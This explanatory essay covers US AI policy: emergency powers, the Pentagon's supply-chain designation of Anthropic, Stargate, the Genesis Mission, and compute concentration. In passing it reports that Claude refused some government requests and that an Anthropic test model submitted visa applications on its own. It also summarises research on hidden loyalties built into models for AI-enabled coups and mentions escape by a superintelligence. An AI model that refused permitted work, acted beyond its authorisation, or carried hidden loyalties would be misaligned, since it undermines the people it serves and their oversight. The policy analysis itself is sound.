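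Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026. In its list, the Brennan Center connects the emergency to a February order on coal power and national defence, and to five decisions on 20 April under the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government pay for production capacity. But his July 2025 order to speed up permits for large data centres and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, relied mainly on ordinary powers.

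### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted contractors to allow all lawful uses.

Several outlets reported that he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said officials had talked of using the software without the company's agreement and had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vaid (2026), in *Pentagon gives ultimatum to Anthropic over AI curbs*, reported the same two threats. Amodei replied that they contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential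 to national security and the other as a danger to it.

It is unclear whether the Act would have allowed this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that it depended on exactly what the government demanded. The Act lets the government have its orders filled first when it buys a product that a company already sells. It less clearly lets the government remove the seller's conditions, and even less clearly lets it make a company train a different model.

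The courts did not settle this question, because the government carried out its other threat and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both labels, and in August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), published on the conservative site PJ Media, explains that the statute in her case defines supply-chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert government systems.

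On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this broader statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

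The Pentagon therefore won by citing something that might happen. It had some past evidence, since PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Anthropic also cited a possible future, in which unreliable models choose targets and software watches everyone. The ruling lets the Pentagon and its contractors stop using Claude in defence work, a much smaller step than forcing Anthropic to supply it.

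### Emergency as a claim about time

In *Emergency Futures* (2017), Anderson treats "emergency" as a claim about time. Someone who declares an emergency says that the situation is exceptional and urgent but also, more hopefully, that there is still time to act, as in the interval Anderson and Adey found in British exercises.

This helps explain why officials find emergencies attractive in AI policy. Trump's energy declaration described a coming shortage that could still be avoided, and Hegseth's Friday deadline created an interval where none had existed. This also suggests asking of any such claim what will close the interval and what officials will do before then that they could not do afterwards.

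*Slow Emergencies* (2020), which Anderson wrote with Kevin Grove, Lauren Rickards and Matthew Kearnes, is about harms that build up gradually and that governments often fail to treat as emergencies, especially when they affect people who already suffer racial discrimination. For example, officials can declare an emergency to keep an old coal plant running because a blackout would be sudden and visible, but the illness that the plant's smoke causes nearby develops over years without any declaration.

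In *Future Emergencies* (2015), the sociologists Sven Opitz and Ute Tellmann argue that law and the economy handle time differently, so the same feared event affects them differently. Courts usually judge what someone has done by rules that already existed, which lets people plan. A future emergency presses courts to decide before the facts exist. The two Anthropic cases show how much then depends on the statute. Under one statute, the judge looked for signs that the company would act as a saboteur, while under the other it was enough that officials had a reasonable fear.

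### Can an emergency over AI end?

Defenders of emergency powers first argue that such powers let governments act quickly. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, the Energy Department let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. Congress could not have debated the order in time, and it lasted only a few days. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue more generally, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and moves faster. They also doubt that emergency powers usually outlast their cause.

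Congress wrote these powers in advance, and courts can hold presidents to what it wrote. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In February 2026 it ruled that the main emergency law behind sanctions did not let Trump impose tariffs, and he withdrew them the same day. But judges are much more willing to decide what an emergency allows than whether one exists. A month after the ruling, Trump renewed the trade emergency he had declared to justify the tariffs.

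Somin (2026) writes in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often tried to turn emergency powers into "blank checks". The problem is worse when the danger always remains in the future. If officials predict every January that a disastrous AI system will arrive within two years, they have the same reason to renew the emergency each time.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The legislature would have to keep voting to extend an emergency, at first by a simple majority and later by 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. This would have ended many of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list. But it would let just over a fifth of the legislature end an emergency that was still real, which is a serious drawback if the forecasts of superintelligence are right.

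A simpler remedy is to make officials state the end condition when they declare the emergency. The energy emergency could expire once every regional grid had met its reserve target for two consecutive summers. The 2023 reporting rule could have ended after three years of reports without a dangerous result. If an official can't name an end condition, the power probably belongs in an ordinary statute that Congress can debate and amend.

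Emergency reasoning can also slow AI down. A 2025 Texas law requires new large users of electricity to let the grid operator cut them off during a shortage, and in August 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its grid. The federal government has responded to the same worry, that data centres will need more power than the grid can supply, by keeping coal plants open.

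## National AI projects and the concentration of computing power

American politicians who want new data centres have called for national projects, which they repeatedly compare with the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

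| Step | Future cited | Money or powers | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | China builds AGI first | Advice only | No such programme |
| Stargate, January 2025 | American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of jobs | $500 billion of private money, promised over four years | One Texas campus nearly or fully built, others under construction |
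| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | American research twice as productive within a decade | Over $5 billion from federal agencies, $2.5 billion in computing and services from partners | 297 research projects |
| Order on "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | A "new era" of "limitless opportunities" | No new money | New names for the technology and some offices |
| White House accord, September 2026 | AI models that hack, or help people make weapons | Voluntary promises | A timetable that starts on 31 December |
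| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | A lost race, an attack, a stifled industry | Power to investigate and recommend | A report due in February 2027 |

The commission wanted Congress to offer AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and to have the Pentagon give AI equipment top priority among defence orders. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out at the time that the commission's long report contained little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

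### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a venture to build AI data centres across America. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said AI would help doctors design cancer vaccines for individual patients.

The first campus is in Abilene, Texas. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle told investors in September it had delivered six of the eight buildings there. Epoch AI puts the capacity of those six at 618 megawatts and estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, which would bring the campus to roughly 820 megawatts. OpenAI had said that $500 billion would pay for about 10 gigawatts. Nearly halfway through the four-year plan, Abilene accounts for about 8 per cent of the planned capacity.

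Other campuses are much bigger. In November Texas issued a permit for 620 gas engines, with a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts, to power the Stargate Frontier campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another campus will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028. That site alone would then have the millions of chips that Amodei thought AI would need to surpass nearly everyone.

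Far more data centre capacity has been announced than built. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported in July that the Stargate project faced serious risks and that its organisers had yet to show they could turn the plan into working data centres. The next month, OpenAI leased a further 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

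### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's own AI project. Trump's November 2025 order told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and data so that scientists could use AI across them, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says the US spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that Genesis should double the "productivity and impact" of that money within a decade (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*).

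This forecast has no agreed measure, and without one nobody will be able to say in 2035 whether Gil was right. He and two laboratory directors declined to define success by any single result, which is reasonable for a programme that covers fusion, space and biology. One possible measure is research productivity, the growth in output that a given research effort yields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that continued for ten years, it would fall to about 59 per cent of today's level. To double today's level, Genesis would have to make American research more than three times as productive as the trend implies.

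Congress has not funded anything on this scale. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers rejected the White House's $1.2 billion budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and senators proposed at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. The department has still chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals (fewer than 6 per cent), and teams have prepared hundreds of datasets for AI use.

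Some of the cost may fall on other scientists, though Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The partners' $2.5 billion consists of computing, model access and similar services. These may cost a company much less to provide than a customer would pay, and they get scientists used to that company's products.

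### A new name, an accord and a task force

According to Hindustan Times, the order of 29 September 2026 that renamed AI was meant to improve public opinion of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. OpenAI may similarly start calling data centres "compute campuses" to win people over, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

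In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes and contracts continue unchanged. Marine Corps guidance also says the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same.

The accord that six companies signed the same day has more substance. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. RedState's writer, who had worked for 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noticed that the accord set no standards for the auditors to apply.

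On 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by the January date. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies have hired auditors, but the companies will write the standards themselves, so an auditor may find that a company has met a standard that is too low.

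The Super Intelligence Force has so far mostly issued warnings. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but that its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning has some legal backing because one vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that break their public promises. The Justice Department has set up a task force to work with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its aims include preventing misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

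### Is it like building the bomb?

None of the government's projects comes close to the Manhattan Project in spending. Even if agencies spent their whole $5 billion on Genesis in one year, that would be a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's peak spending, scaled to today's economy. Together, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about seven times that scaled peak in 2026, though not all of it on AI or in America.

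The comparison may still influence policy by suggesting what kind of problem AI is. Gibbons argues that people who use it have neglected three subjects: command and control, the difference between nuclear safety and AI safety, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. She finds the analogy partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a first strike, and she sees similar worries about the heads of AI companies.

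Unlike a warhead, which kills people when someone launches it, a released AI model does harm later, through the people who use it. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. A government that thinks mainly of warheads may guard the laboratory but pay too little attention to what happens after release. Gibbons also wants the government to have time to deal with AI's dangers, and a race reduces that time.

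The builders of the atomic bomb could also tell when they had succeeded, because the bomb they tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 exploded. AGI has no agreed test, so a project to "acquire" it could run for as long as officials wanted.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for racing to build AI, because the forecast that motivated it was wrong. Einstein and other scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but by 1942 the German army had given up on making one in time for the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, since he had joined only because of the German threat. Nearly everyone else stayed, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan the following August. Starting the project was reasonable given what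 people knew in 1941, but officials found another reason to continue once the original one had disappeared.

Supporters of comparing a national AI project to the Manhattan Project have a good argument about ownership. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, for a fee of one dollar, and the government kept the patents. After the war, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. If AI is as dangerous as its makers say, it is odd to let them own it and sell shares in it. The Manhattan Project also showed that a government can move very fast, since the bomb was ready less than seven years after the laboratory discovery of fission in December 1938.

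These are reasons for public control, though, and an American government could take control of AI without racing anybody. The comparison has mostly served to support private control instead. Companies have received help with electricity and permits while keeping the profits and patents.

### Who owns the machines

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing.

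The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, near Memphis. It belongs to SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk said that month that it had 550,000 AI chips running, eleven times as many as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. He also says SpaceX, which already has 3 gigawatts of data centres, can add 10 more in 2027. Analysts at SemiAnalysis consider this possible if enough goes right (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*).

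OpenAI depends more on other companies than SpaceX does. Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico campus, and Vantage is building the Frontier campus. This matters if the danger is that someone misuses a model, because the companies that own the chips or buildings can cut off access if they notice. SpaceX makes its own models, owns its largest data centre and generates much of its own power, so fewer outsiders could stop it.

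### One laboratory or many

People have long cited fears about AI to argue that fewer developers should build it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics replied that start-ups, unlike OpenAI, could not afford the lawyers that licensing would require. Altman may also have been sincere, since the rule could be justified and still benefit his company.

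The strongest safety argument for having fewer laboratories is that it would reduce the risk of theft. If six laboratories each had a 5 per cent chance a year of losing their best model to a foreign state, the chance that at least one would lose it is about 26 per cent. If they merged into a single laboratory with the same defences, the chance would be 5 per cent. The merged laboratory would be a more tempting target, but thieves would have to become about five times as likely to succeed there before merging increased the overall risk. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit, and any agreement with China would be easier to check.

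Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue the other side in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a state normally takes the cooperation of many people, and some of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. Engineers could hide a loyalty to one person inside models that everyone else trusts. Or a small group could keep for itself AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

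Each of these is easier when one organisation builds the best AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why having several companies can also check a government. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms and take the government to court, which a government laboratory can't do.

Suppose that the head of any laboratory with the most powerful AI has a 1 per cent chance a year of trying to seize power. With one laboratory and nobody able to resist, the chance of a successful seizure is 1 per cent. With six equal laboratories the chance that somebody tries is nearly 6 per cent, so six are safer only if the other five, or a government using their models, would defeat more than about five attempts in six. They probably could if their models were nearly as good. If one laboratory were far ahead, the others would add little protection. (An ambitious chief executive might also not try if the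 attempt was likely to fail.)

The number of laboratories matters less than how far ahead the leader is and who can see what it is doing. A government could keep the most powerful models at a few well-guarded sites and still give Congress, the courts and outside evaluators access to them. Davidson and his co-authors suggest such measures, including audits for hidden loyalties and rules requiring models to refuse to help with a coup. The White House accord covers hacking and dangerous weapons, but none of its four commitments mentions the misuse of AI by a company's own leaders or by the president.

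Sceptics can rightly answer that armies still consist of people and that no current model could run a state. This is therefore a threat nobody has yet observed, like escape by a superintelligence. But the safeguards would be easy to adopt now, while nobody has such power and those who might later have it can't yet block them.

### Public ownership and shared ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to nationalise the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and notes that an Anthropic researcher puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also suspects that such forecasts help inflate the companies' value. He argues that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something lethal or committing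 fraud, and that the public should take them over in either case.

He proposes to use the Defense Production Act, but the section that let presidents requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and these companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress could pass a new law and pay, as France did when it nationalised its banks in 1982.

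Ackerman's other difficulty is who would be in charge. He objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would give control of their models to the president, who commands that state. Davidson and his co-authors would see this as one of the most dangerous arrangements unless the new law also divided that control.

Some people want countries to share control instead. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI, while governments enforced a limit on everyone else. That would end the race if the great powers joined, but it would also create the largest concentration of computing power.

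America tried something similar with the bomb in 1946, when it offered to put dangerous atomic materials under an international authority, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan failed. Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) prefer the example of Intelsat, the satellite consortium that America and its allies founded in 1964. Votes depended on how much each member used the system, so America began with about 61 per cent and lost its majority as other members' share of use grew. America shared control of Intelsat because it needed partners. It may see less need with AI, since most of the chips are already on its territory.

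### Permission to slow down together

Companies could also agree to slow down and stay separate. American competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, writes in Townhall that the industry has petitioned for an antitrust exemption "to operate safely". He calls the petition dubious and thinks the accord should end it.

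The accord commits companies to monitoring but not to a slower pace, so it doesn't replace an antitrust exemption. A company that slows alone still loses ground. There is a precedent for an exemption in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and protects participants from antitrust claims. In 2020 officials used it to let suppliers of masks and other medical goods coordinate during the pandemic.

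Thayer's suspicion is still warranted. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share their work on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay those controls, and they settled without admitting fault. An antitrust exemption for AI could likewise let the six largest companies set a pace that suits them and shut out other developers. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the agreement, letting any developer join, and making the exemption expire after a year.

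Thayer would rather have companies promise to use at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most a quarter for building better AI. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40 per cent to serve customers. But the amount used for building AI could still grow under this limit. If SpaceX grew from 3 gigawatts to 13, a quarter of the new total would be 3.25 gigawatts, more than its entire capacity today. He says evaluators "already embedded" under the accord could check the promise, but the companies have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

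### Who is protected and who pays

Anderson asks which lives a measure protects and which it abandons, a question that is easier to answer for data centres than for speeches. Officials justify the centres as protection for all Americans against a Chinese lead or a stagnant economy, while the people who live near them bear some of the burdens now.

Kern reports that Oracle representatives have said the Abilene campus will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. The city expects about $30 million a year from the project, or roughly $230 per resident, even after a tax reduction. Sales-tax revenue was running 34 per cent ahead of the previous year through May. Landlords and shopkeepers gain, but rents have risen by nearly half, so a tenant who used to pay $1,000 a month might now pay almost $6,000 a year more. Rents may fall when the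 construction workers leave, but that won't help families who have already had to move.

SpaceX has 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2 that can generate about 2.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that emissions rules will eventually allow it to use only about half of that capacity. Mississippi is letting it run the extra turbines until July 2027, so for now people living downwind breathe more exhaust than the permanent rules allow.

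Expanding the grid to meet forecast demand costs money even if the data centres never open. Companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large projects to the Texas grid, more than five times the most it has ever supplied. The chairman of the state's utility commission says much of that will not come. Texas has responded fairly sensibly with a 2025 law that makes large electricity users prove they control a site, disclose duplicate requests and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. Having to pay gives companies less reason to exaggerate how much power they will use.

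Residents have had less say over whether the projects go ahead. In September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres during an audit of their effects. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause but has said she can't stop projects that already have permits, which gives companies a reason to get theirs before she takes office on 19 January. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres by then.
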